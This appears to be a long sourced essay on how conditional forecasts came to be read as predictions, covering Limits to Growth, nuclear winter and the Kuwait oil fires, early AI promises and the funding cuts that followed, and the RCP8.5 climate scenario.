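The most careful criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, in a book by Cole and colleagues that appeared abroad as *Models of Doom* (1973). The group met the MIT team before publishing it. One member, Christopher Freeman, called the MIT study "Malthus with a Computer", after the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food. The Sussex researchers thought that using a computer gave the MIT team's assumptions undeserved authority, and that the model neglected changes in technology and social values. But they agreed that the problems were urgent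 and that dealing with physical limits would take radical political change. They also printed a reply in which the MIT team accused them of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems", meaning that they picked at details that didn't affect the overall pattern.

Three of the original authors published an update, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus (1992) returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* and found the new model little different from the old. He also found a mistake in the update's proposed industrial output of $350 per person, which its authors thought could provide the material comfort of Europe in 1990. Average income in the rich countries was then about $20,000. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure was supposed to mean consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of 11.

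### Checking the model against the data

Later researchers compared World3 with events since 1972. According to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023), Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run better than the other scenarios he tested, and he found the same in 2012 with forty years of data.

Gaya Herrington made a similar comparison in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), using four scenarios from a later version of World3. She looked at population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution, and added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. The two best fits were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one that assumes very rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The standard run was no longer among the two best fits.

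These comparisons cannot yet show whether a decline is coming, because the scenarios that best fit the data are similar until about now. Suppose steady growth up to 2020 had a 90% chance if a collapse is coming after 2030, and a 95% chance if no collapse is coming. After fifty years of data, a reader who began by thinking the two outcomes equally likely should still give collapse a 49% chance.

The data did rule out one scenario, in which society stabilises itself. Herrington (2022) notes that history had departed from it significantly. But this only confirms that governments did not stop growth, and does not show what will happen as a result.

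The 1992 version is easier to test because Nordhaus read dates off its baseline run. In that run, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaked around 2010 and then shrank by about 4% a year, which would have cut it to roughly half its peak by 2026. Neither decline happened. The authors never offered their graphs as exact predictions, but errors this large count against the model's timing and make "tracking the standard run" a generous description of its record.

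Modellers can recalibrate World3 to remove such errors, as Nebel did. Another evaluation, which the blog netzero2050 describes in *Limits to Growth Update*, concluded that the original analysis had the right direction but that the turn would come later and more gradually. That may be true, but a good fit to past data doesn't support a model that was adjusted to produce it. Only data from after the adjustment can test the model, and if each new version moves the peak further ahead, that test is repeatedly postponed.

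### What happened to trust and policy

The book clearly influenced political language, especially in West Germany. Seefried traces its influence in the thinking of Chancellor Willy Brandt, who said that awareness of the damage done by purely quantitative growth was spreading fast. His Social Democrats put "quality of life" in the title of their 1972 election manifesto. The book also deeply impressed Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat who left his party and helped found the Greens. In Britain, the magazine *The Ecologist* drew on the MIT work for its *Blueprint for Survival*, which led to the founding of the party that later became the Green Party. The Liberals campaigned in 1974 for "controlled economic growth", but Labour, which cared most about jobs, took little notice. Neither country set out to end growth, and Seefried warns that the effects of such studies on politics are hard to measure.

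Economists distrusted the book mainly because they thought it neglected prices and technology. They raised these objections within weeks of publication, long before any date in its scenarios could pass. Four years later, the research institute Resources for the Future repeated them in *Limits to the Growth Debate* and judged that the study's scientific foundations looked "even weaker than at the time". Nordhaus wrote in 1992 that such criticisms had convinced many people that markets and technical change could keep scarcity from slowing growth much.

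The impression that *The Limits to Growth* predicted an early exhaustion of minerals comes more from misquotation than from the book itself. The New York Times review shows how easily even professional economists could leave out the conditions attached to its scenarios. But nobody has measured how many readers got their idea of the book from such reviews and how many got it from the book's own firmer statements.

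Some historians and defenders put more weight on the campaign against the book. MacNeil cites the historian Kerryn Higgs, who argues that talk of "doomsday" was effective in blunting the criticism of growth and is still popular with think tanks and economists. The label certainly lasted, but it is much less clear that anyone coordinated the attacks. Bardi suspects that the *Economic Journal*, which published Nordhaus's 1973 article, refused to print Forrester's reply, but he has no record that Forrester ever submitted it there. The Sussex researchers also printed the authors' rebuttal in their own book, which they would hardly have done if they were trying to silence them. Nordhaus explains the loss of public interest differently, saying that oil prices, debt and slow wage growth gave people more immediate worries.

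He thought past false alarms did not justify ignoring new ones. The fact that boys had mistakenly cried wolf "does not mean that the woods are safe", he wrote. He dismissed the model but took global warming seriously.

Supporters of the book have also presented its conditional scenarios as forecasts, much as some climate researchers later treated a worst-case emissions scenario as the expected one. In 2021 the Club of Rome, which had commissioned the original study, announced Herrington's results under the title *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*.

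## Nuclear winter (1983–1991): a scientific scenario launched in a magazine

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. Like the forecast of collapse in *The Limits to Growth*, the forecast of nuclear winter came from a computer model and depended on a stated condition, in this case a war that has not happened. Its best-known advocate was Carl Sagan, an American astronomer and television presenter. In 1991 Sagan applied similar reasoning to burning oil wells in Kuwait, and his prediction, which scientists could check, was wrong.

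### How smoke could cool the Earth

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires across huge areas. Burning oil, plastics and asphalt give off soot, which strongly absorbs sunlight. The heat of the fires carries the smoke upwards, and sunlight lifts it further by warming the soot and the air around it. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay up for months or years and spread around the world. Sunlight then heats the upper air instead of the ground.

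The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of four uncertain quantities: the area burned, the fuel per square kilometre, the share of the fuel that turns into soot, and the share of the soot that rises that high. If all four were 30% lower than estimated, the total would be only about a quarter of the expected amount, and if all four were 30% higher, it would be almost three times that amount.

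Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, pointed out in 1982 how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, but they did not calculate temperatures. Sagan and four colleagues did, using models built to study volcanic eruptions. They reported in *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon et al., 1983), published in *Science*, that in many of the wars they simulated, daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise".

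Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons (equal to 5 billion tons of TNT) in 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power hitting cities and industry. Inland temperatures fell nearly 40°C, to −25°C, and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. In another scenario, 1,000 small warheads totalling only 100 megatons hit city centres, and the cold was almost as severe.

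The one-dimensional model followed a single column of air and left out the winds that bring warmth from the oceans. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) estimated that these winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%. He left this correction out of the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety", along with an effect that might have made the cold last longer. Readers would have taken the uncorrected temperatures as the scientists' best estimate.

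### Publicity before the paper

In April 1983 almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The public first heard of them on 30 October, when Sagan described them in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A two-day conference in Washington began the next day. The organisers had hired a public-relations firm in the spring, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account. The *Science* paper came out on 23 December, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay, in the winter issue, still listed it as "in press".

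In the *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told readers that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". The climate model could not show this, and the claim depended on what biologists thought the cold and dark would do. Paul Ehrlich was lead author on the biologists' companion paper in *Science*, and the famines he had predicted for the previous decade had not occurred.

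Sagan argued that scientists had repeatedly underestimated nuclear weapons. A 1954 test had exploded with about twice the expected force and dropped fallout on inhabited islands, and nobody realised until 1973 that large explosions could damage the ozone layer. Nuclear war also can't be studied by experiment. He asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better or worse than calculated.

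That is a good reason for governments to take an unproved danger seriously, but a much weaker one for publishing in *Parade* first, since the *Science* paper followed less than eight weeks later. Far more scientists had examined the work at the April meeting than a journal would normally ask, which partly answers the complaint. But outsiders who wanted to check the *Parade* article had no paper to read, and three years later the critic Russell Seitz was still complaining that the supporting data were unpublished.

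Some colleagues were harsher. George Rathjens of MIT, whom Sagan had thanked for his help with the *Foreign Affairs* essay, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Both remarks appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on Seitz's blog. They are accusations of dishonesty, which better calculations could not refute.

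### From winter to autumn

Three-dimensional models included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, so they generally gave milder results. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, helped produce one of these in 1984. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) made the case for a milder outcome in *Foreign Affairs*, and people began to talk of a "nuclear autumn".

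*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that by the early 1990s improved models put the average cooling over land at 10 to 20°C. This is half the original figure or less, but the consequences would not shrink in proportion. Sagan had written in his essay that cooling of 12 to 15°C, which is within the revised range, would wipe out American wheat and corn. Thompson and Schneider also still expected grave harm.

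The word "autumn" suggested something much gentler. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a *Wall Street Journal* article published that November, Seitz (1986) declared that the theory had been "laid to rest" alongside the "Population Bomb". When the original five scientists lowered their estimates in 1990, the *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear winter theorists pull back" (Browne, 1990). Opponents certainly used an ordinary scientific correction as proof of a hoax, though whether people generally trust a source less after it revises a claim is a separate question that experiments can test. More than twenty years later, Alan Robock and Brian Toon were still trying to correct the impression that the theory had been disproved or reduced to an autumn, in a passage quoted in *Nuclear Winter* (Appel, 2009).

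### The Kuwait oil fires

On 22 January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan appeared on the American news programme *Nightline* to discuss what would happen if Iraq burned Kuwait's oil wells. Zimmer (1992) quotes his answer in the magazine *Discover*. Sagan said the effects would be "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America the next year. He said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia and "perhaps" for much of the Northern Hemisphere. Eight days later he wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the smoke could cool much of the hemisphere and demonstrate the nuclear winter theory, according to *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992).

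Other scientists disagreed before the main fires began. The British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory expected local cooling but little effect on global temperatures. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that Livermore's Michael MacCracken compared the worst plausible pollution to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Oil experts also rejected the fear of a nuclear winter, but partly because of a mistaken estimate that at most 1 to 2 million barrels a day would burn (Los Angeles Times, *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*).

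The retreating Iraqi army set fire to about 600 wells and other installations. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, describe how two aircraft sampled the smoke in May and June. About 4.6 million barrels of oil a day were burning, more than twice the oil experts' worst-case estimate. In parts of the Gulf the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight, and Bahrain had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. But the monsoon did not disappear, and Hobbs and Radke concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant.

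The smoke had not risen far enough to reach the stratosphere, which starts at about 13 kilometres in that region. The aircraft never found it above 6 kilometres. The fires burned efficiently and produced about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case predictions. Salt from water that came up with the oil made the smoke paler, so it absorbed less sunlight and got less lift from it. Stable layers of air also held the smoke down. The particles attracted water, which probably allowed clouds and rain to remove them within days.

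The Kuwait oil fires were a good test of Sagan's prediction about their effects, but only a partial test of nuclear winter. They made less than 1% of the smoke that scientists expected from a full-scale nuclear war, and they burned at scattered wells instead of merging into firestorms over cities. Because the smoke never reached the stratosphere, scientists also could not use the fires to learn how long soot would stay there.

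The nuclear winter calculations had assumed that about 6% of burning petroleum would become soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6% and 2.8% at two burning pools of oil, which they thought were the best match for oil fires in a nuclear war. The calculations also assumed that petroleum would supply about 34% of all the soot, so replacing 6% with the average of the two measurements would cut the total by about a fifth. This is a real correction, but it rests on only two fires and is far too small to refute the theory.

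Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant" because the fires were so much smaller. He also blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out". He had a point about television, since Sagan spoke for only about two minutes. But saying "there's a one-in-three chance" takes no longer than saying that famine is in the cards. Sagan had also offered the fires as a demonstration of the theory, and critics could fairly hold him to that, though they went much too far in treating the result as a refutation.

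Other teams in the field, from Britain and Germany, had used more complex models and predicted something close to what happened in Kuwait. Yet the public remembered Sagan, and a press report in 1992 said he "got burned". Zimmer wrote that many people might now wonder whether to believe climate modellers about global warming. Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on *Nightline*, later cited Kuwait in an article for the Independent Institute that called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science". *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment*, published by the conservative website American Thinker in 2018, still presented the fires as a real-world test of the 1983 model.

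### What governments did with it

Congress held a hearing on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war in September 1982, a year before the *Parade* article, and several more in 1984 and 1985. It also ordered a report from the Pentagon. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) accepted that the climate might suffer but concluded that this only strengthened the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. Sagan told a House hearing that the report would earn "a 'D,' or maybe a 'C minus'" as a student paper. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*.

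Almost everyone found support in nuclear winter for policies they already wanted. Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts in weapons, and President Reagan used it to justify his missile defence programme. The Soviet government said the theory was proven and that America should therefore accept Soviet arms control proposals. But Leon Gouré, a political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that it had affected Soviet military doctrine or civil defence planning.

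Some of the scientists believe their warning made a large difference, and Robock and colleagues titled a 2023 article "How nuclear winter has saved the world, so far". Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the warning had a significant effect on arms reductions, which the end of the Cold War explains more easily. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, judge that the consequences of nuclear use have remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy. Hearings and speeches show that politicians had heard of the climate findings, but not that anyone changed a target list or a negotiating position because of them.

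### The return of the research

Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and partly to the mixture of science and politics. But in their own count of publications, output had already fallen to one or two studies a year by 1987, so neither the end of the Cold War nor the Kuwait fires can explain the first decline. The 1986 revision and the quarrels around it may have contributed, but researchers also tend to move on once they have done the most obvious calculations.

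Major studies stopped in 1994 and resumed in 2007, when Toon, Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) found that 150 million tonnes of smoke from a superpower war would still cause a nuclear winter, and that it would last longer than earlier models had suggested because the smoke would rise higher.

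| Estimate | War or smoke assumed | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 5,000 megatons | Nearly 40°C, inland |
| Early 1990s | Large US–Soviet war | 10–20°C, average over land |
| 2007 | 150 million tonnes of smoke | 7–8°C, global average |
| 2007 | 100 small weapons, India and Pakistan | 1.25°C, global average |

The global averages include the oceans, which cool much less than land, so the table exaggerates the fall between the early 1990s and 2007.

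In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. An earlier study of the same war with the same climate model had found up to 1.6°C of cooling. The teams differed over how much fuel would burn and whether firestorms would form, and therefore over how high the smoke would rise. Robock and Toon objected that the fire Los Alamos had modeled was not typical of dense cities. Researchers at Livermore then found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but a faster recovery than in the earlier study.

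The uncertainty is still enormous. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives a 90% interval of 0.004°C to 4°C for the next large nuclear conflict, a thousandfold range. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) described the people still doing this research as a "small subset of scientists" who were completely convinced of the danger.

Nuclear winter is again a respectable subject for official study. Congress commissioned a new study in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025, their first comprehensive one since 1985. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026). Better models and renewed fear of nuclear war both helped, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from improvements in the science. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear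 War Affect Climate?*, still describes scientists as divided, so the recovery did not depend on winning over the critics first. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who co-wrote the Academies' report, told the *Bulletin* that the work had made her realise how much depends on the fuel at the target and on how the smoke rises.

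## Early promises about AI (1957–1974) and the cuts in funding

Several early forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) had deadlines, so anyone could check them once the dates had passed, whereas no nuclear war has tested the forecast of nuclear winter. The AI forecasters promised benefits and depended on government funding for their research. According to a popular account, governments lost patience with the broken promises and cut funding in the 1970s, causing the first "AI winter".

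### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

In November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

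Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. With a colleague, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems, and a computer in Illinois was composing music. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few", but he gave no probability for any of the predictions.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). People who knew chess had doubted the date from the start. One specialist, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

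The mathematical prediction took even longer to come true. Some earlier result arguably fulfilled it, but by the end of 2026 it had clearly been met. That September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) credits both people and AI with crucial contributions. In October the company released 372 more results, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical algorithm can approximate the best answer even slightly better than a standard method does.

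On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The next day Lean's maintainers certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs that computers can check.

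Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not strictly qualify, because a human proposed the hypothesis long before a machine proved it. But OpenAI's results also include a faster way to multiply matrices and an answer to a quantum computing problem that Aaronson calls the opposite of what most specialists expected. The prediction has therefore come true even on a strict reading, about 59 years late.

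Fortune (1958) made almost the same prediction the year after the speech, but said only that a computer might "someday" prove a new theorem. The magazine turned out to be right, and the two scientists were wrong only because they had set a ten-year limit. Without that limit, though, nobody could have shown their forecast to be mistaken.

### The perceptron and the *Life* article

The perceptron was a machine that learned to sort images. Its Mark I version was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Its inventor, Rosenblatt (1958), announced that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which was no bolder than Rosenblatt's own article. Networks descended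 from the perceptron became the leading method of image recognition only in the 2010s, and they needed millions of pictures labelled by people.

The most notorious forecast of the period is attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who may never have made it. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers supposedly told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic.

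Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for a study commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, found good reasons to distrust Darrach's article. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could, with the right equipment, work alone on the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of Shakey's builders said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Minsky said he had really believed that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years", but this is also open to doubt, because Muehlhauser could trace that account back only to 1981.

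Minsky's optimism is clear even without the *Life* quotation. In 1967, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

| Forecast | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | 2026 at the latest |
| Computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
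| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Perceptron recognises its surroundings | "About to" happen in 1958 | 2010s, with human training |
| Machine has average human intelligence (*Life*, disputed) | 1973–1978 | Missed by decades |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky) | Roughly the 1990s | Missed by decades |

Muehlhauser thinks people also exaggerate Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do any work a man can do. Simon went on to say that people would keep jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, but this is a point about economics. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at accounts and twice as good at gardening, its owner may leave the gardening to the person, although the machine could do both. The technical claim was as strong as it sounds. In *There Was No "First AI Winter"*,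 published in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon as saying, also in 1960, that machines could replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation had become worried about its slow progress. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a review by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had been a sceptic for years. When Minsky offered in 1961 to bet on what computers would eventually be able to read, Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

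ALPAC concluded in November 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, with "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful results. A few systems were already in service, and many of their readers were content with poor translations if they came quickly, but the panel saw no need for further investment. It recommended developing tools to help human translators instead.

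After the ALPAC report, the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects at universities. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. His later history, *Machine Translation*, says that it ended most funding for a decade and that the research revived in the 1980s. The report also hurt the reputation of people who had made no promises. Hutchins writes that an interest in machine translation became "something to keep quiet about" and was "almost shameful".

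The panel judged machine translation on its cost and quality, which would have been just as disappointing without the promises. The promises probably had more effect on how long sponsors were willing to wait. *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, a notice published in Communications of the ACM at the time, said that bad publicity had put the technology's future in doubt when it was "a scant twelve years old".

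### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support, so it turned to James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) set out only to describe how the field looked to "a lay person" after two months of reading its literature. John McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI laboratory and was hardly neutral, but readers can check his complaint against the report.

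Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but he opposed the more ambitious work that aimed to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. He judged that no part of the field had made the impact once promised. The council printed his survey with comments from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One of the four was Donald Michie, who ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. The government then ended support for AI at all but two universities, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites.

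Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues more cautiously that the council steered Lighthill beforehand, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the council was also worried about costs. If officials already wanted to close the laboratory, the field's failed promises gave them an argument for doing so but were not their main reason.

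### Did missed forecasts cause an AI winter?

The dates fit the popular account badly. ALPAC reported a year before Simon and Newell's deadline, so the passing of that deadline could not have influenced it, and none of their predictions was about translation. Lighthill submitted his survey in July 1972, before the earliest date in the *Life* article. Simon and Newell's chess deadline had passed by then, so it could have influenced him.

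Technical limits explain a good deal of the cuts. Early programs often worked by searching through possible steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the problem. With 30 options at each step, there are 810,000 sequences of four steps and more than 650 billion of eight. A program could therefore do well in a small demonstration but be useless on larger problems. In the 1970s computer scientists proved that many of AI's central problems were hard in this way. Research on neural networks like the perceptron had already lost nearly all its funding after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions could not do certain things. They were committed to a rival approach, and their result had nothing to do with a missed forecast date.

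American defence policy also changed. By some accounts, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had provided over half of the money spent on AI worldwide. Most of it went to MIT and Stanford, and the agency did not demand specific results. During the Vietnam war, Congress came to think the military had too much influence over universities. It restricted the agency to funding work with a direct military purpose. This change is known as the Mansfield Amendment, though Haigh dates the decisive law to 1973. Researchers in other fields also lost funding that had come with few demands, regardless of what they had predicted.

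Historians disagree about whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Some date it from the British cuts and the fall in ARPA funding around 1973. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 the field's "boomtimes". Haigh denies that there was a general winter and points to the membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI specialists, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than that of its parent body. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he described a "frost" at a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period.

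Haigh's membership figures measure interest better than funding, since a researcher could lose a large grant and still pay the subscription. They rule out a collapse of the field, but not severe cuts at Edinburgh or MIT. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh places the real AI winter after the collapse of a government-funded boom in the 1980s.

The broken promises probably contributed to the funding cuts. The field had few sponsors and little to sell, so its leaders had to persuade those sponsors that a breakthrough was close. They did this partly by presenting narrow successes as steps towards general intelligence, which left them open to criticism when someone like Lighthill questioned the connection. More modest claims might have softened the criticism, but they would not have made the programs work or stopped Congress from changing the rules.

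### What later researchers did with the lesson

The famous forecasts were more optimistic than the field as a whole. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Muehlhauser found that most early publications contained nothing about the speed of progress, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to write about it.

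He also found that a collection of 65 published forecasts was not very diverse. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A sample like this cannot support the common claim that AI experts always predict too much too soon.

Individual forecasters also revised their dates, but the revisions received much less attention than the original predictions. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

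After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The same collection contains only three individual forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992, and Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey until 2005. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984. Senior scientists there warned that excitement about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks, would end in disaster, but their warning did not prevent the slump.

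Researchers at first kept the name "artificial intelligence". Its use in books rose through the 1970s, and in 1979 they founded an American association with the term in its title. Many of them came to prefer labels such as "machine learning" only after the later crash.

This caution may have made the field slower to warn about the dangers of AI. Good had written about self-improving machines by 1959, and *Life* quoted Minsky as fearing that "the spiral could get out of control", though he disputed the article's quotations. By the 1990s much of the discussion had moved to futurists on internet mailing lists. Aaronson recalls that in 2006 most of his colleagues still considered an AI takeover in their lifetimes a fantasy, and writes that he and they were wrong about its importance. But he does not blame the failed forecasts of the 1960s, and the weakness of machines in the following decades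 was a good reason for scientists not to worry yet. Silence probably did little harm in 1980, but it did more once the machines improved, because by then few people in the field were used to discussing the subject.

Britain restored its funding in the 1980s because Japan had announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers and American companies were starting to make money from expert systems, not because any of the old predictions had come true. Deep Blue's victory came more than a decade later, after Newell had died. Machine translation was in practical use by the 1980s, but Hutchins found in 1996 that many people still repeated its "failure" as an indisputable fact.

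## The RCP8.5 climate scenario (2011–2026): a worst case used as the expected case

Climate researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as a high-end case for climate models, not as a prediction. In this scenario, the world adopts no climate policy, burns far more coal and warms by more than 4°C by the end of the century. Over the next decade, many people came to treat it as the expected outcome. In May 2026, after a new paper described such emissions as implausible, President Trump announced that the United Nations' climate scientists had admitted they were wrong.

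### Four pathways for climate models

A climate model cannot predict how much coal people will burn, so its users must supply future emissions, or the resulting greenhouse gas concentrations, as inputs. In 2007 the IPCC asked researchers for a new set of these inputs that every modelling centre could share. In *The representative concentration pathways* (2011), van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues describe how they reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose four "pathways", or RCPs, that spanned the range.

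The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, which measures how much human emissions have changed the Earth's energy balance. In RCP8.5 the planet gains an extra 8.5 watts per square metre. People sometimes misread the number as a temperature. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5.

RCP8.5 is a baseline scenario, meaning it assumes no climate policy. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world in which the population reaches 12 billion, incomes grow slowly, and energy efficiency improves at half its historical rate. Clean technology stays expensive, easily extracted oil and gas become scarce, and coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100. Later papers usually report a fivefold increase. Part of the difference may come from the starting year, since coal use grew by nearly half in the decade before 2011.

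RCP8.5's developers placed it near the 90th percentile of the baselines in the literature, so about nine in ten published baselines had lower forcing. This doesn't mean a world without climate policy had a 10% chance of reaching that level, because modellers don't draw scenarios at random from the possible futures, and a whole field can share a mistaken assumption about coal. In 2011 van Vuuren's team wrote that the pathways "should not be interpreted as forecasts" and that none of them had a likelihood attached.

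### How it became "business as usual"

The founding paper on RCP8.5, by Riahi and colleagues, described the scenario as "a relatively conservative business as usual case". Energy modellers use "business as usual" to mean a baseline, but most other readers will take it to mean what happens if we carry on as we are. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that the label was "incorrect" where it suggested a likely outcome, and that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". The 2011 papers never called it likely, but a climate scientist who called it business as usual could have cited Riahi and colleagues for the phrase.

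Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame "a breakdown in communication" between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Gavin Schmidt, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that climate modellers want a low, a middle and a high pathway, and that the reasons behind each one are "a secondary concern". Climate modellers who need only the greenhouse gas concentrations have little reason to read papers on coal prices.

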